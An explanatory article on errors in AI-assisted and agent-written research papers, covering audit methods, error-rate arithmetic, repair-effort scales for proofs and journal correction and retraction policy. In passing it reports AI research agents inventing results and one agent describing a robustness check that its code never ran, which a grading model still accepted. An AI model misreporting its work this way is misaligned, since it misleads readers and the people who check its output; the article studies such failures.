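# Errors in AI-assisted research papers: which can be corrected and which invalidate the result

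## How AI is used in writing papers, and how errors are counted

Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search the literature, write code, draft text and work out proofs. The resulting papers contain errors also found in older papers, such as wrong signs and miscopied numbers, and some that used to be rare, such as references to works that don't exist. Authors can correct many of these errors by changing a line, without affecting the result. Other errors remove the evidence for a paper's central claim, the result other people would cite it for, and the authors then have to rerun experiments, find a new proof or withdraw the paper.

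Reported error rates range from less than 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the audits and has little to do with how careful the authors were. The auditors checked different kinds of papers with different methods, and some counted errors per reference while others counted them per paper.

### AI-assisted and agent-written papers

An AI-assisted paper has human authors who used a language model for some of the writing, searching, coding or reasoning. In an agent-written paper, an AI agent does both the experiments and the writing, largely on its own. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with access to a computer. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses its next step.

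Much of the evidence on what human authors do with these models comes from their own statements. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) searched 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and found a disclosure of AI use in 64% of them. Of those disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. These statements deserve some caution, because 95 submissions contained an identical statement that the model had no part in the ideas, the methods or the experimental design.

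Most of the agent-written papers that researchers have audited come from benchmarks. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents the same fifteen open research problems, from fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A language model with access to the agents' files then judged each paper's integrity. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the released judgments in *Beyond fabrication* and report that only 21 of the 135 papers passed.

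The 84% failure rate cannot be assumed to hold for AI-assisted papers. If the ICLR disclosures are roughly right, people ran most of the experiments in those papers, and a model that only edits the prose has little opportunity to report the wrong training run. The benchmark also counts every attempt, whereas human researchers abandon projects that go badly and never submit them. And the judge could open the agents' code and logs, which conference reviewers rarely can, so a defect that causes an agent-written paper to fail might go unnoticed in an AI-assisted one. For the same reasons, a low error rate among papers with human authors is no evidence that an agent working alone would do as well.

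The figure of 21 in 135 depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers using a different model in different software, twice as many passed. Error rates also vary between agents, which a single overall rate would hide. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares three coding agents and reports rates of underpowered experiments, which are too small to support firm conclusions, of 82.1% for Kimi Code, 41.0% for Codex and 25.6% for Claude Code. But Codex invented results far less often than Claude Code did, partly because it tended to present its papers as pilot studies.

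### How much text comes from a language model

Disclosures cover only what authors choose to report, so some researchers estimate AI use from the text itself. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, did this for arXiv, the online archive where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post their papers. They removed proofs and paragraphs of prose from papers from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and had fifteen language models write each missing passage using the rest of the paper. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the human passages from the generated ones. To survey arXiv, they sampled papers that contain a proof, randomly chose one proof and one paragraph of prose from each, and calculated the share of passages the classifier flagged.

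| Year | Maths, prose | Maths, proofs | Computer science, prose | Computer science, proofs | Other fields, prose | Other fields, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 2024 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | 6.0% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| 2026 (to August) | 18.8% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 38.1% | 29.3% |

In 2026, the detector attributed 18.8% of prose passages and 12.5% of proofs in mathematics papers to AI. In computer science, the shares were 42.5% and 37.3%. AI use in mathematics started late and is still rising, with detected shares of 23.1% and 17.6% in August 2026. Because the sample contains only papers with proofs, the computer science figures describe only the more theoretical part of that field.

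False alarms explain almost none of this. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.01% of human-written passages. On papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021, the detector flagged 0.008% of the proofs and 0.003% of the prose.

Missed passages are the larger problem, so the true shares are probably higher. At that threshold the detector catches about 85% of proofs and 92% of prose from the five commercial models in its training data. At a slightly stricter threshold, it caught only between 39% and 47% of passages from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Human text reworded by a model also tends to escape detection. A companion detector for plain text flagged only 7.6% of proofs and 13.1% of prose that a model had rewritten for fluency, although it flagged polished peer reviews much more often.

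How far the flagged text contradicts the disclosures is harder to say. A later version of the detector has a separate category for human text that a model has polished. It put at most 1.1% of recent arXiv passages there in any month, against up to 31.1% that it judged AI-generated, which sits badly with disclosures that mention little beyond editing. But the same version took 44% of polished test proofs for purely human ones, so it may be missing a good deal of honest polishing. The organisers of NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, met a clearer mismatch. They allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes in that year's position papers, and 273 of the 969 submissions still scored 100% on Pangram, a commercial detector. (Such a score does not mean that a model wrote every sentence.)

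These shares are not error rates, because the detectors respond to style. In a test where another language model refereed the proofs, the detectors flagged none of the human-written proofs that it judged incorrect, and they flagged correct AI proofs nearly as often as incorrect ones. One flagged passage also can't show whether an agent produced the whole paper.

### Three ways of finding errors

The most direct approach is to look for mistakes in real papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to search published machine-learning papers only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. People then reviewed a sample of what it flagged. This kind of audit studies errors as they naturally occur. However, nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper,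 so the audit can show how many of the flags were right but not how many errors the checker missed.

To get around this, researchers plant errors themselves. They alter a formula or a number in a copy of a paper, run the checker, and see whether it finds the change. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also runs the checker on an unaltered copy of each paper to detect false alarms. Planting can go wrong. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a review of 40 inserted errors found that 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. A more basic problem is that planted errors may not resemble the ones authors actually make, which *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) treats as its most important limitation. A checker that does well on altered signs in formulas could still miss the errors that matter most.

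Both approaches examine only the text of the paper, so they cannot detect a number taken from the wrong experiment if the paper reports it consistently. The remaining method is to compare the paper with the code and logs behind it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that this is usually impossible in conventional publishing because readers never receive the outputs of the run. Agent benchmarks can keep every file, which makes the comparison possible.

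*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, and audits that also used the records of the work were right 81.5% of the time. The test set was balanced between sound and flawed cases, so guessing would have scored about 50%. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reported a robustness check covering 30 items from one historical text and 14 from another. The code contained no such check, but a language model that graded the report without looking at the code gave it full marks.

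Comparing a paper with its logs can confirm that a number came from the experiment the paper names, but it can't reveal that the experiment was badly designed, because the logs will still be consistent. The comparison also requires that the records be available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% of them release code but only 38% release the random seeds and run records that an outsider would need to repeat the work.

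### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are real errors. Recall is the share of all real errors that the checker flags.

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision and recall. It flagged 316 possible errors in real papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the planted errors. Both rates are needed to estimate the number of errors from a count of flags. If the checker flags 100 possible errors, about 83 are real, and if those are 60% of the total, the papers contain roughly 139. That total assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which may well be false.

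Even a good checker's precision drops sharply when the error is rare. Suppose that one reference in 1,000 is invented, and that a checker catches every invented reference but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. In 100,000 references it flags 100 invented ones and 999 genuine ones, a precision of about 9%. Real audits have the same problem. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, conservative checking by hand confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references, or 6.5%, were invented. An audit that reports raw flags instead of confirmed cases therefore gives a poor estimate of how many references are invented.

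### Rates per reference and rates per paper

An item-level rate is the share of references, numbers or claims that are defective. A paper-level rate is the share of papers with at least one defect of a given kind. The two can differ by a factor of 40 or more for the same set of papers.

Suppose that each reference has probability r of being invented, independently of the others. A single reference is then genuine with probability 1 − r, and all n references in a paper are genuine with probability (1 − r)^n. The probability that the paper has at least one invented reference is

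1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 0.1% and n = 40, about 3.9% of papers, or one in 26, contain at least one bad reference, even though only one reference in a thousand is bad. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found a similar contrast in conference proceedings. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed their check, yet roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two likely invented references.

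Independence is a poor assumption, though, because invented references tend to cluster. An author who pastes an unchecked bibliography from a chatbot is likely to end up with several, while an author who looks up every entry has none. Clustering lowers the share of affected papers. In the example above, 100 papers contain 4,000 references, of which four are invented. These affect 4% of the papers if each is in a different paper, but only 1% if all four are in the same one. For papers of similar length, the share of affected papers equals r × n divided by the average number of invented references per affected paper.

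*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports 13 invented references among 9,012 checkable ones in 50 survey papers on language models, a rate of 0.14%. At about 180 references per paper, about 23% of the papers would have had at least one if invented references occurred independently rather than in clusters. Only four papers (8%) did, and two of those contained 11 of the 13.

Fifty papers is a small sample, and the average number of invented references per affected paper differs between literatures. The survey papers average 3.3. The 30 cases in *Testing Our Foundations* lie in 14 papers, an average of 2.1. A large biomedical audit in the *Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.4. Because these averages differ, no single factor converts a count of invented references into a count of affected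 papers, and a paper-level rate requires counting the papers themselves.

The same arithmetic applies to numbers, equations and steps in a proof. If a paper reports 200 numbers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the paper has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong number. Most such papers would contain an error, even though 99% of the numbers across them would be right.

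## What makes an error correctable

Whether authors can correct an error depends on whether the central claim relies on the faulty part and how much work it would take to replace that part.

### Dependence and repair cost

A reader can test whether a paper's central claim depends on a defective part by crossing out that part and everything derived from it, then checking whether the rest of the paper still supports the claim. In a paper claiming that a classifier is more accurate, an invented reference in the paragraph on the field's history can be removed because the accuracy figures don't depend on it, but removing the figures themselves would leave the claim unsupported. If two independent experiments support the same claim, losing one weakens the claim but leaves it with some evidence.

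Readers have to decide which claim is central before they can judge whether an error is correctable, and they can disagree about that claim. For example, a paper may report that a new training method works and also explain why. An error in the explanation matters little to someone who cites the paper for the method, but it invalidates the result for someone who cites the paper for the explanation.

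Repair effort is the least work that would make the defective part correct, from changing a word to running a new experiment or finding a new proof. If the central claim doesn't depend on that part, the authors can usually delete it instead, so high repair effort matters mainly for parts the paper needs.

The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it can be corrected or whether it invalidates the result. A theorem may be true even if its written proof has to be redone. Manuel Eberl described such a case to Lawrence Paulson and other users of Isabelle, a program for checking proofs. Nobody could easily repair the published proof, and the eventual solution was a much more complicated proof of a stronger statement.

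A tiny error can do far more damage. Suppose a paper models a disturbance x in some system and derives

dx/dt = −kx, with k positive.

Suppose a paper models a disturbance with dx/dt = −kx, where k > 0. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−kt), so the disturbance dies out, and the paper's central claim is that the system is stable. If the sign is wrong and the correct equation is dx/dt = +kx, the disturbance grows as e^(kt) and the system is unstable. Changing one character corrects the equation, but no further editing can make the central claim true.

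After finding the repair that takes the least work, someone also has to check that the central claim still follows from the repaired paper. A defect invalidates the result if the claim depends on a part that only new research can replace, or if the correct replacement doesn't support the claim.

A single failed proof can also undermine a whole paper if the other results depend on it. Retraction Watch's *Honest errors take down math paper* (2015) describes a retraction by the mathematician Mohamed Amouch and two coauthors. To prove their Theorem 2.2, they had to split a Hilbert space (a generalisation of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions) into two subspaces, each of which a given operator maps into itself. The construction didn't work, which left the theorem and everything they had derived from it unproved. They then tried to prove one of the later results, a spectral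 mapping theorem, without using Theorem 2.2. A successful proof would establish that result even though Theorem 2.2 remains open.

### A scale for repairs

The amount of work needed to fix a flaw is a vague measure, so two referees could agree about a flaw and still disagree about how serious it is. Huang and colleagues, whose detector supplied the arXiv figures above, wrote a stricter procedure for grading proofs with a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They assume that every published proof compresses some steps and leaves some hypotheses unstated, so asking whether a proof has a defect would always get the answer yes. They instead ask the model how much work it would take to make the proof correct.

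The model, called the judge, goes through the proof line by line and lists every imperfection, including trivial ones. It then picks the worst and tries to repair it. The outcome determines which of four levels applies, and each level requires evidence that someone else can check.

| Level | When it applies | What the judge must produce |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | A genuine search found only cosmetic or notational slips | A list of findings that shows the search took place |
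| One line | There is a real gap, and the judge can close it | The missing step or missing hypothesis, written out |
| Nontrivial | The one-line repair fails | The new argument that the proof needs, and the reason the short route fails |
| Unfixable | The statement is false, or the central construction cannot exist | A counterexample to the statement, at least in outline |

The judge must also copy the faulty passage word for word from the proof, which stops it from objecting to something that isn't there. Huang and colleagues don't ask the judge for its confidence, because they had found that its confidence on this task was uninformative.

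The evidence requirements are the most useful part of the scale. A referee who writes that a step "needs more detail" has not shown whether the authors can supply the detail in a sentence or will need six months, so under these rules the complaint gets no level. If a referee finds a counterexample to one step of a proof, a different argument may still prove the theorem, so "unfixable" requires a counterexample to the theorem itself.

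Huang and colleagues apply this idea only to proofs, but it also applies to experiments. Someone who says that a wrong number needs only a local change should be able to supply the correct number and the log it came from. If they say instead that the experiment must be rerun, they should be able to explain why the existing logs are not enough.

The grade depends only on the worst defect, so three cosmetic slips still count as cosmetic. Huang and colleagues also warn the judge that three findings which all look serious are probably one problem that it has split into three. This is a sensible guard against human or AI referees who list so many minor faults that the paper looks beyond repair. But it assumes that the repairs are compatible. If one lemma turns out to need n ≥ 3 and another n ≤ 2, each can be repaired in a line, but a theorem that uses both no longer applies to any n.

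Besides the level, the judge gives a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means a gap that a careful reader could close in one line, 5 or 6 a gap that needs a new argument, 7 or 8 a proof that doesn't establish its claim and has no clear way to be repaired, and 9 or 10 a false claim. To test the scores, Huang and colleagues used 17 proofs from withdrawn ICLR 2026 submissions in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and 13 control proofs that reviewers had described as correct. The mean severity was 7.08 for the flawed proofs and 4.23 for the controls. A randomly chosen flawed proof scores higher than a randomly chosen control with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

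That is a real signal but a fairly weak basis for decisions about single papers. Of the 17 flawed proofs, 12 scored at least 5, as did two of the 13 controls. The other five flawed proofs got scores that would normally mean a one-line gap or less. With samples this small, the share scoring at least 5 could plausibly be 44% to 90% for flawed proofs and 2% to 45% for controls.

At the observed rates, if 100 of 1,000 proofs had a serious flaw, a cut-off of 5 would flag about 71 of them and about 138 sound ones.

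The test also assumes the reviewers are correct. If a reviewer missed a real flaw in one of the controls, a high severity score for that control counts against the judge when it should count in its favour. The comparison covers only the severity scores, and Huang and colleagues report no similar test of the four repair levels. The judge's "nontrivial" rating therefore deserves only as much trust as the explanation that comes with it, which a mathematician can read.

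### Theorems that are false as printed

The scale is hard to apply to theorems that are false as printed but easy to correct. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main results of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A paper can leave some conventions unstated because human readers fill them in, but a Lean statement has to include every condition.

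After reviewing the translations by hand, the team audited each one with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found no mathematically significant problems in 32 papers and mistakes in the team's translations of 11 others. In the remaining seven, the published paper omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false.

Some errors can be corrected by adding a missing condition. Manjul Bhargava's 2025 theorem on random polynomials with integer coefficients needs the degree n to be at least 3, because it fails for n = 2. A paper by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao omits the condition that a certain set must not be empty. Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park bound a threshold probability by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number that measures the size of the sets involved. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm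 is zero, so the theorem would require a positive probability to be at most zero. Adding the condition ℓ ≥ 2 fixes this.

The error in Bhargava's theorem meets the requirements for two levels. The judge could give n = 2 as the counterexample required for "unfixable", or add "n ≥ 3" as the missing hypothesis required for "one line". The error also fits two ranges of severity scores, since a gap that a reader can close in one line scores 3 or 4 and a false claim with a counterexample scores 9 or 10.

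Other parts of the procedure favour the milder reading. Huang and colleagues tell the judge to assume that a missing hypothesis probably appears elsewhere in the paper, and to avoid objections that rely on values the paper's setting would exclude. Under that rule, an empty set might not count as a defect. More usefully, the judge records in a separate field whether the conclusion is true as stated, true after restatement, probably true but unproven, or false. "One line" and "true after restatement" describe Bhargava's theorem accurately. The scale works best if the judge assigns the level with the smallest repair for which it can supply the evidence, and keeps "unfixable" for theorems that no modest restatement can save.

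Restating a false theorem corrects the error only if the new theorem is still the result people would cite the paper for. This limit is needed because a strong enough assumption will make almost any false theorem true. Suppose a paper claims that an optimisation method converges on nonconvex functions, which can have many separate low points, but the proof works only for convex ones. Restricting the theorem to convex functions makes it correct, but the paper was interesting only for the nonconvex case, and the convex result may have been known for decades.

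The *Annals* papers pass this test easily. When Browning and colleagues found problems with a printed statement during their own review, they consulted its authors, who confirmed that the extra hypotheses didn't change the intended result. By 2 October 2026, other groups had also submitted computer-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 Lean statements, so those 40 are true as the team wrote them.

One slip that the human reviewers caught looks much like the sign error in the stability example. Alexander Smith's paper defines a constant as the least real number with a certain property, when it should be the greatest. No least number exists in that case, and another of Smith's papers gives the right definition, so a reader can tell what Smith meant. The error in the stability paper can't be corrected this way, because the wrong sign carries through to the conclusion.

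The seven papers make up 14% of the set. The share in mathematics as a whole could be higher or lower, because Browning and colleagues started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean instead of taking a random sample.

Some *Annals* theorems have failed more seriously. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of failed proofs that includes a 1999 theorem in the journal. Its author, Semyon Alesker, retracted it in 2007 with the words "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Adding a condition could not fix the theorem, which needed a new proof that nobody had. On the repair scale this error is "nontrivial", since a broken proof is not a counterexample. No option in the status field fits well, because "probably true but unproven" is a stronger claim than Alesker was willing to make.

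### How journals classify errors

Editors make a similar decision when someone reports an error in a published article. Many follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), and medical journals also follow guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE).

A correction is the usual remedy for errors that don't invalidate a paper's conclusions. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* asks the journal to publish a notice detailing the changes, post a new version of the article and keep earlier versions. The changes can be small. A published *Correction* to an article about research on parental alienation includes a replacement sentence that differs from the original only in citing "2015a" instead of "2015".

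A correction can also be very large. When coding mistakes or miscalculations put wrong numbers throughout an article, ICMJE still recommends a correction if the direction and implications of the results stay the same. This is close to the test of dependence, since the amount of wrong text doesn't matter. Other guidance puts more weight on size. In Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*, an erratum corrects a small, isolated portion of an otherwise reliable article. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. The ICMJE rule seems better for a paper in which one bug has shifted every number by a tenth of a point.

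COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for articles so seriously flawed that readers can't rely on their findings and conclusions. They state that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. The 2019 edition advised against retracting only the bad experiment and keeping the rest, because partial retractions make it hard for readers to tell which parts of the article they can still trust.

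ICMJE also allows retraction with republication (also called replacement), in which the journal retracts the article and publishes a corrected version with an explanation. This suits an honest mistake, such as a misclassification, that substantially changes the results or conclusions. The underlying science must appear valid, and the new version must pass further review. The stability paper could qualify if a finding that the system is unstable would interest readers. In 2019 COPE described the practice as uncommon.

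Mathematics fits these categories awkwardly, because a theorem can be true even if its published proof is wrong. COPE received a query about authors who had found an error in a proof they had published 19 years earlier. They thought the main theorem should still be true, but they would have to look for a new proof and rewrite the text completely. Members of COPE's council replied that the journal should retract the article if the proof was its main intellectual contribution. If the authors had already made good progress on a new proof, the journal could publish it alongside the retraction, after an independent check. If the article had merit despite the mistake, an erratum might be enough. On this view, the decision depends on how well the article supports its theorem, and it isn't enough that the theorem is likely to be true.

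The council members added that the article's age should make no difference. ICMJE, however, accepts that an editor may reasonably decide not to correct a paper more than about ten years old, because the authors or data may be unavailable and a correction may have less effect on research or medical practice.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an article is reliable, the journal can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers without retracting the article. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE recommends one when a credible concern will take several months or so to resolve. The notice can also be permanent. An AI-assisted paper could easily receive one if its authors have lost the logs for an important number, since nobody can show whether the number is right.

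In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains that editors assess whether a paper is credible, while the authors' institution determines whether they meant to mislead and whether they are culpable. An editor who is confident that an article is unreliable shouldn't wait for the institution to finish investigating.

A paper with sound experiments and a correct central claim can still be retracted, so retraction counts are a poor measure of how many results have failed. COPE's grounds for retraction include plagiarism, copyright infringement and unverifiable authorship. The 2025 version also lists undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that can justify retraction. *Transparency of retracting* (2018), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, attributes about 20% of retractions to unintentional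 errors or flawed methods and most of the others to misconduct.

### A worked example

As an example, an invented paper presents a new method for training models to answer questions. It reports a score of 71.2% on a standard test, against 68.2% for the baseline, the best earlier method. The central claim is that the new method scores higher. The paper also includes a lemma that motivates the method and an ablation, an experiment in which the researchers remove one component to see how much it contributes. A careful reader finds six defects in the paper.

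| Defect | Does the central claim depend on it? | Least work to deal with it | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A background reference does not exist | No | Delete or replace the reference | None |
| (b) The baseline's own paper gives 68.7, not 68.2 | Yes | Change the number | The margin shrinks by 0.5 |
| (c) The lemma omits a condition | No | State the condition | None |
| (d) The test log gives 70.9, not 71.2 | Yes | Change the number | The margin shrinks by 0.3 |
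| (e) The authors selected the model on the test set | Yes | Select the model on other data and test it again | Unsupported until the rerun |
| (f) Nobody ran the ablation | No | Delete the ablation and what it explains | None, but the paper no longer explains why the method works |

The invented reference is the easiest error to correct, whatever penalty a conference might impose for it. Adding the missing condition to the lemma takes one line, but the authors should also check that their experiments satisfy it. If they don't, the lemma no longer applies to the method they tested, though the accuracy comparison still stands because it rests on the test scores.

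Correcting both scores reduces the new method's margin from 3.0 points to 70.9 − 68.7 = 2.2, so it still scores higher. The authors have to change the numbers wherever they appear, including the abstract and any figures, but they don't need to run any new experiments. If the paper had instead claimed that its method was the first to exceed 71%, the smaller of the two corrections, from 71.2 to 70.9, would have falsified the central claim.

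These two corrections also show an exception to the rule that small faults don't add up. Suppose the original margin had been 0.7 points. Correcting the baseline alone would leave 0.2, and correcting the new method's score alone would leave 0.4, but correcting both would put the new method 0.1 points behind. Someone who graded each error separately and kept only the worst would miss the reversal. Numerical errors that affect the same comparison have to be corrected together before anyone judges the claim.

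When researchers select a model on the test set, they can't correct the reported score from their logs, because the logs don't contain the correct one. Researchers are supposed to choose among versions of a model using a separate validation set, and to use the test set only for the final measurement. If they train 20 versions and report the one with the highest test score, that score will reflect luck as well as the model's quality.

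The size of the luck depends on the number of questions. For a true accuracy p and a test of n questions, chance alone gives a score a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.46 percentage points. If all 20 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, or 0.9 points, so the method would probably keep some of its 2.2-point lead. With only 1,000 questions, the expected inflation is 2.7 points, more than the whole lead, though a 2.2-point lead on a test that small would be unreliable anyway. The true inflation is smaller because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. The calculation can suggest whether the claim is likely to survive, but it doesn't replace a proper measurement.

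How long that measurement takes depends on what the researchers saved. If they kept all 20 versions, they can choose the best one on the validation set and evaluate only that one, perhaps in an afternoon. If they deleted the other 19, they have to train them again first.

Replacing the missing ablation would also take an experiment, possibly an expensive one. But the authors can instead delete the ablation and the claim that a particular component is responsible for the gain, without affecting the comparison with the baseline. A paper whose central claim was that explanation could not be corrected this way. A journal might also treat the error as more serious than the table indicates. An ablation that nobody ran is a fabricated result, and COPE treats fabrication and misrepresentation as grounds for retraction, so a journal could retract the article even though its main comparison was correct.

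If this paper were published with only the first four defects, it would need no more than a correction. The test-set selection makes the remedy depend on the new score. A score of 70.1 would leave a lead of 1.4 points, and a correction would probably still suffice if the test set were large enough. A score of 68.5 would put the method behind the baseline and make the central claim false. The journal would then have to retract the paper or replace it with one that reports the negative result.

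## How many errors published papers contain, and how many overturn the result

Papers contained many errors before language models could write them, so an error rate for AI-assisted papers means little without one for ordinary papers. The largest count comes from Bianchi and colleagues, who ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. It is much harder to tell how many of these overturn a central claim, because most sources on serious errors start from papers that somebody has already corrected or withdrawn.

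### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

In the checker, one copy of GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes. A second copy rechecks the list, removes false alarms and marks the mistakes that could be substantive. A smaller model then sorts the mistakes by type, and a final component either proposes a correction or returns "No immediate fix".

| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper, all years | Earliest papers | Latest papers | Papers with a potentially substantive flag |
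|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 (2025) | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 (2025) | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 (2025) | 36.0% |

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%). The ICLR papers from 2018 already averaged 4.1 flags each. They are the closest to a purely human baseline, since no language model of that time could have drafted a usable paragraph for them.

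Nobody has confirmed most of these flags. If the checker did as well on the whole sample as in its tests, 4.66 flags correspond to about 3.9 real mistakes, or about 6.5 including the ones it missed.

The count would be of very little use if people had not reviewed a sample of the flags. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models read full articles from eight journals and answered whether each had "clear errors", and the answers depended far more on the model than on the journal. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. DeepSeek R1 70B answered yes for only 58% of the *Humanities* articles for which it gave a yes or no.

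Rivin's (2025) survey of mathematics papers, *From Euler to Today*, has the same weakness. It reports that an AI system found errors in 3.6% of geometric topology papers and 13.6% of papers on the history of mathematics and related topics. These percentages can't serve as a baseline for mathematics, because the survey describes no sample that other mathematicians checked and some of its figures contradict each other. For example, it gives the error rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. The system also flagged seven works by Leonhard Euler, but for four of them it concluded that its own argument was wrong as well.

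In the machine-learning papers, 54.0% of the flagged mistakes were in formulas, derivations or proofs. Another 31.4% were in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references, such as citing Figure 7 instead of Figure 2. These shares partly reflect which errors the checker detects best, since it found 66.7% of the planted mathematical errors but only 53.8% of the planted cross-reference errors.

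### How many of the mistakes are substantive

Across the three venues, the checker marked about 27% of papers as having a potentially substantive mistake. Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious, so a paper can have a substantive mistake and still have a valid result. For example, one ICLR paper reported using 15 million pairs from a dataset of 30 million, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million. The checker and a human reviewer classed this as substantive because it could mislead readers, but the authors could presumably correct it by changing two numbers.

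Other substantive mistakes do far more damage. A paper on optimal control compares a policy that always takes one action with one that picks actions at random from a continuous range. Its proof divides the first policy's probability density by the second's. But the first policy puts all its probability on a single point, so it has no density and the ratio doesn't exist. According to the human reviewer, this mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

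Another paper claimed that, under certain conditions, a type of neural network always gives different graphs different outputs. The reviewer found a counterexample in two graphs that each have two unconnected nodes, with values 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and 3 in the second. Suppose the network has one layer, which turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 2. The output depends on all the values from before and after the layer, regardless of order. Those values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs, so the outputs are identical. Recording which values came before the layer and which came after would rule out this counterexample, but the theorem would then be about a different network.

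People reviewed the checker's flags in 60 papers and judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes (33%) to be substantive. The share would be lower in papers generally, because the researchers drew the 60 from papers in which the checker had already flagged a substantive mistake.

The checker had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, or 1.27 per paper. As a rough correction, if the 27% of papers with such a flag average that many and the others have none, about 9% of the real mistakes it found are substantive. However, the reviewers considered 14 of those 76 mistakes minor and 24 of the other 187 substantive. If they would reclassify mistakes at the same rates in the remaining papers, the share rises to about 19%. So perhaps one mistake in ten to one in five is substantive under this broad definition, and an unknown fraction of those invalidate the central claim.

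Disagreements of this kind are hard to avoid in mathematics. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of issues in mathematics papers, notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos because both can involve only a couple of symbols.

The proposed fixes also indicate how serious the mistakes are. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker proposed 207 fixes, and people judged 157 of them correct, which is 75.8% of the proposals, or 65% of the mistakes. One fix repaired a proof that a function on matrices is a norm, a measure of size, by correcting only its symbols. The proof had ‖μM‖ = μ‖M‖, which fails when μ is negative, instead of ‖μM‖ = |μ|‖M‖. It also treated the triangle inequality, G(a + b) ≤ G(a) + G(b), as an equation.

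The checker offered no immediate fix for the other 33 mistakes, typically because the paper contradicted itself or would need substantial rewriting. Authors can resolve some contradictions more easily than the checker can. For example, one paper gives 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in a table. A reader may not be able to tell which is right, but the authors could check their code.

### Why AI does not simply explain the increase

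The average number of flags per paper rose by 55% at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and by 27% at ICLR over seven years. The timing fits poorly with language models being the cause. Bianchi and colleagues describe the growth as steady, and the ICLR series starts more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The detector that Huang and colleagues ran on arXiv attributed less than 5% of computer science prose to AI before 2025. Even if every one of those passages had contained an extra mistake, AI could explain little of the rise up to then.

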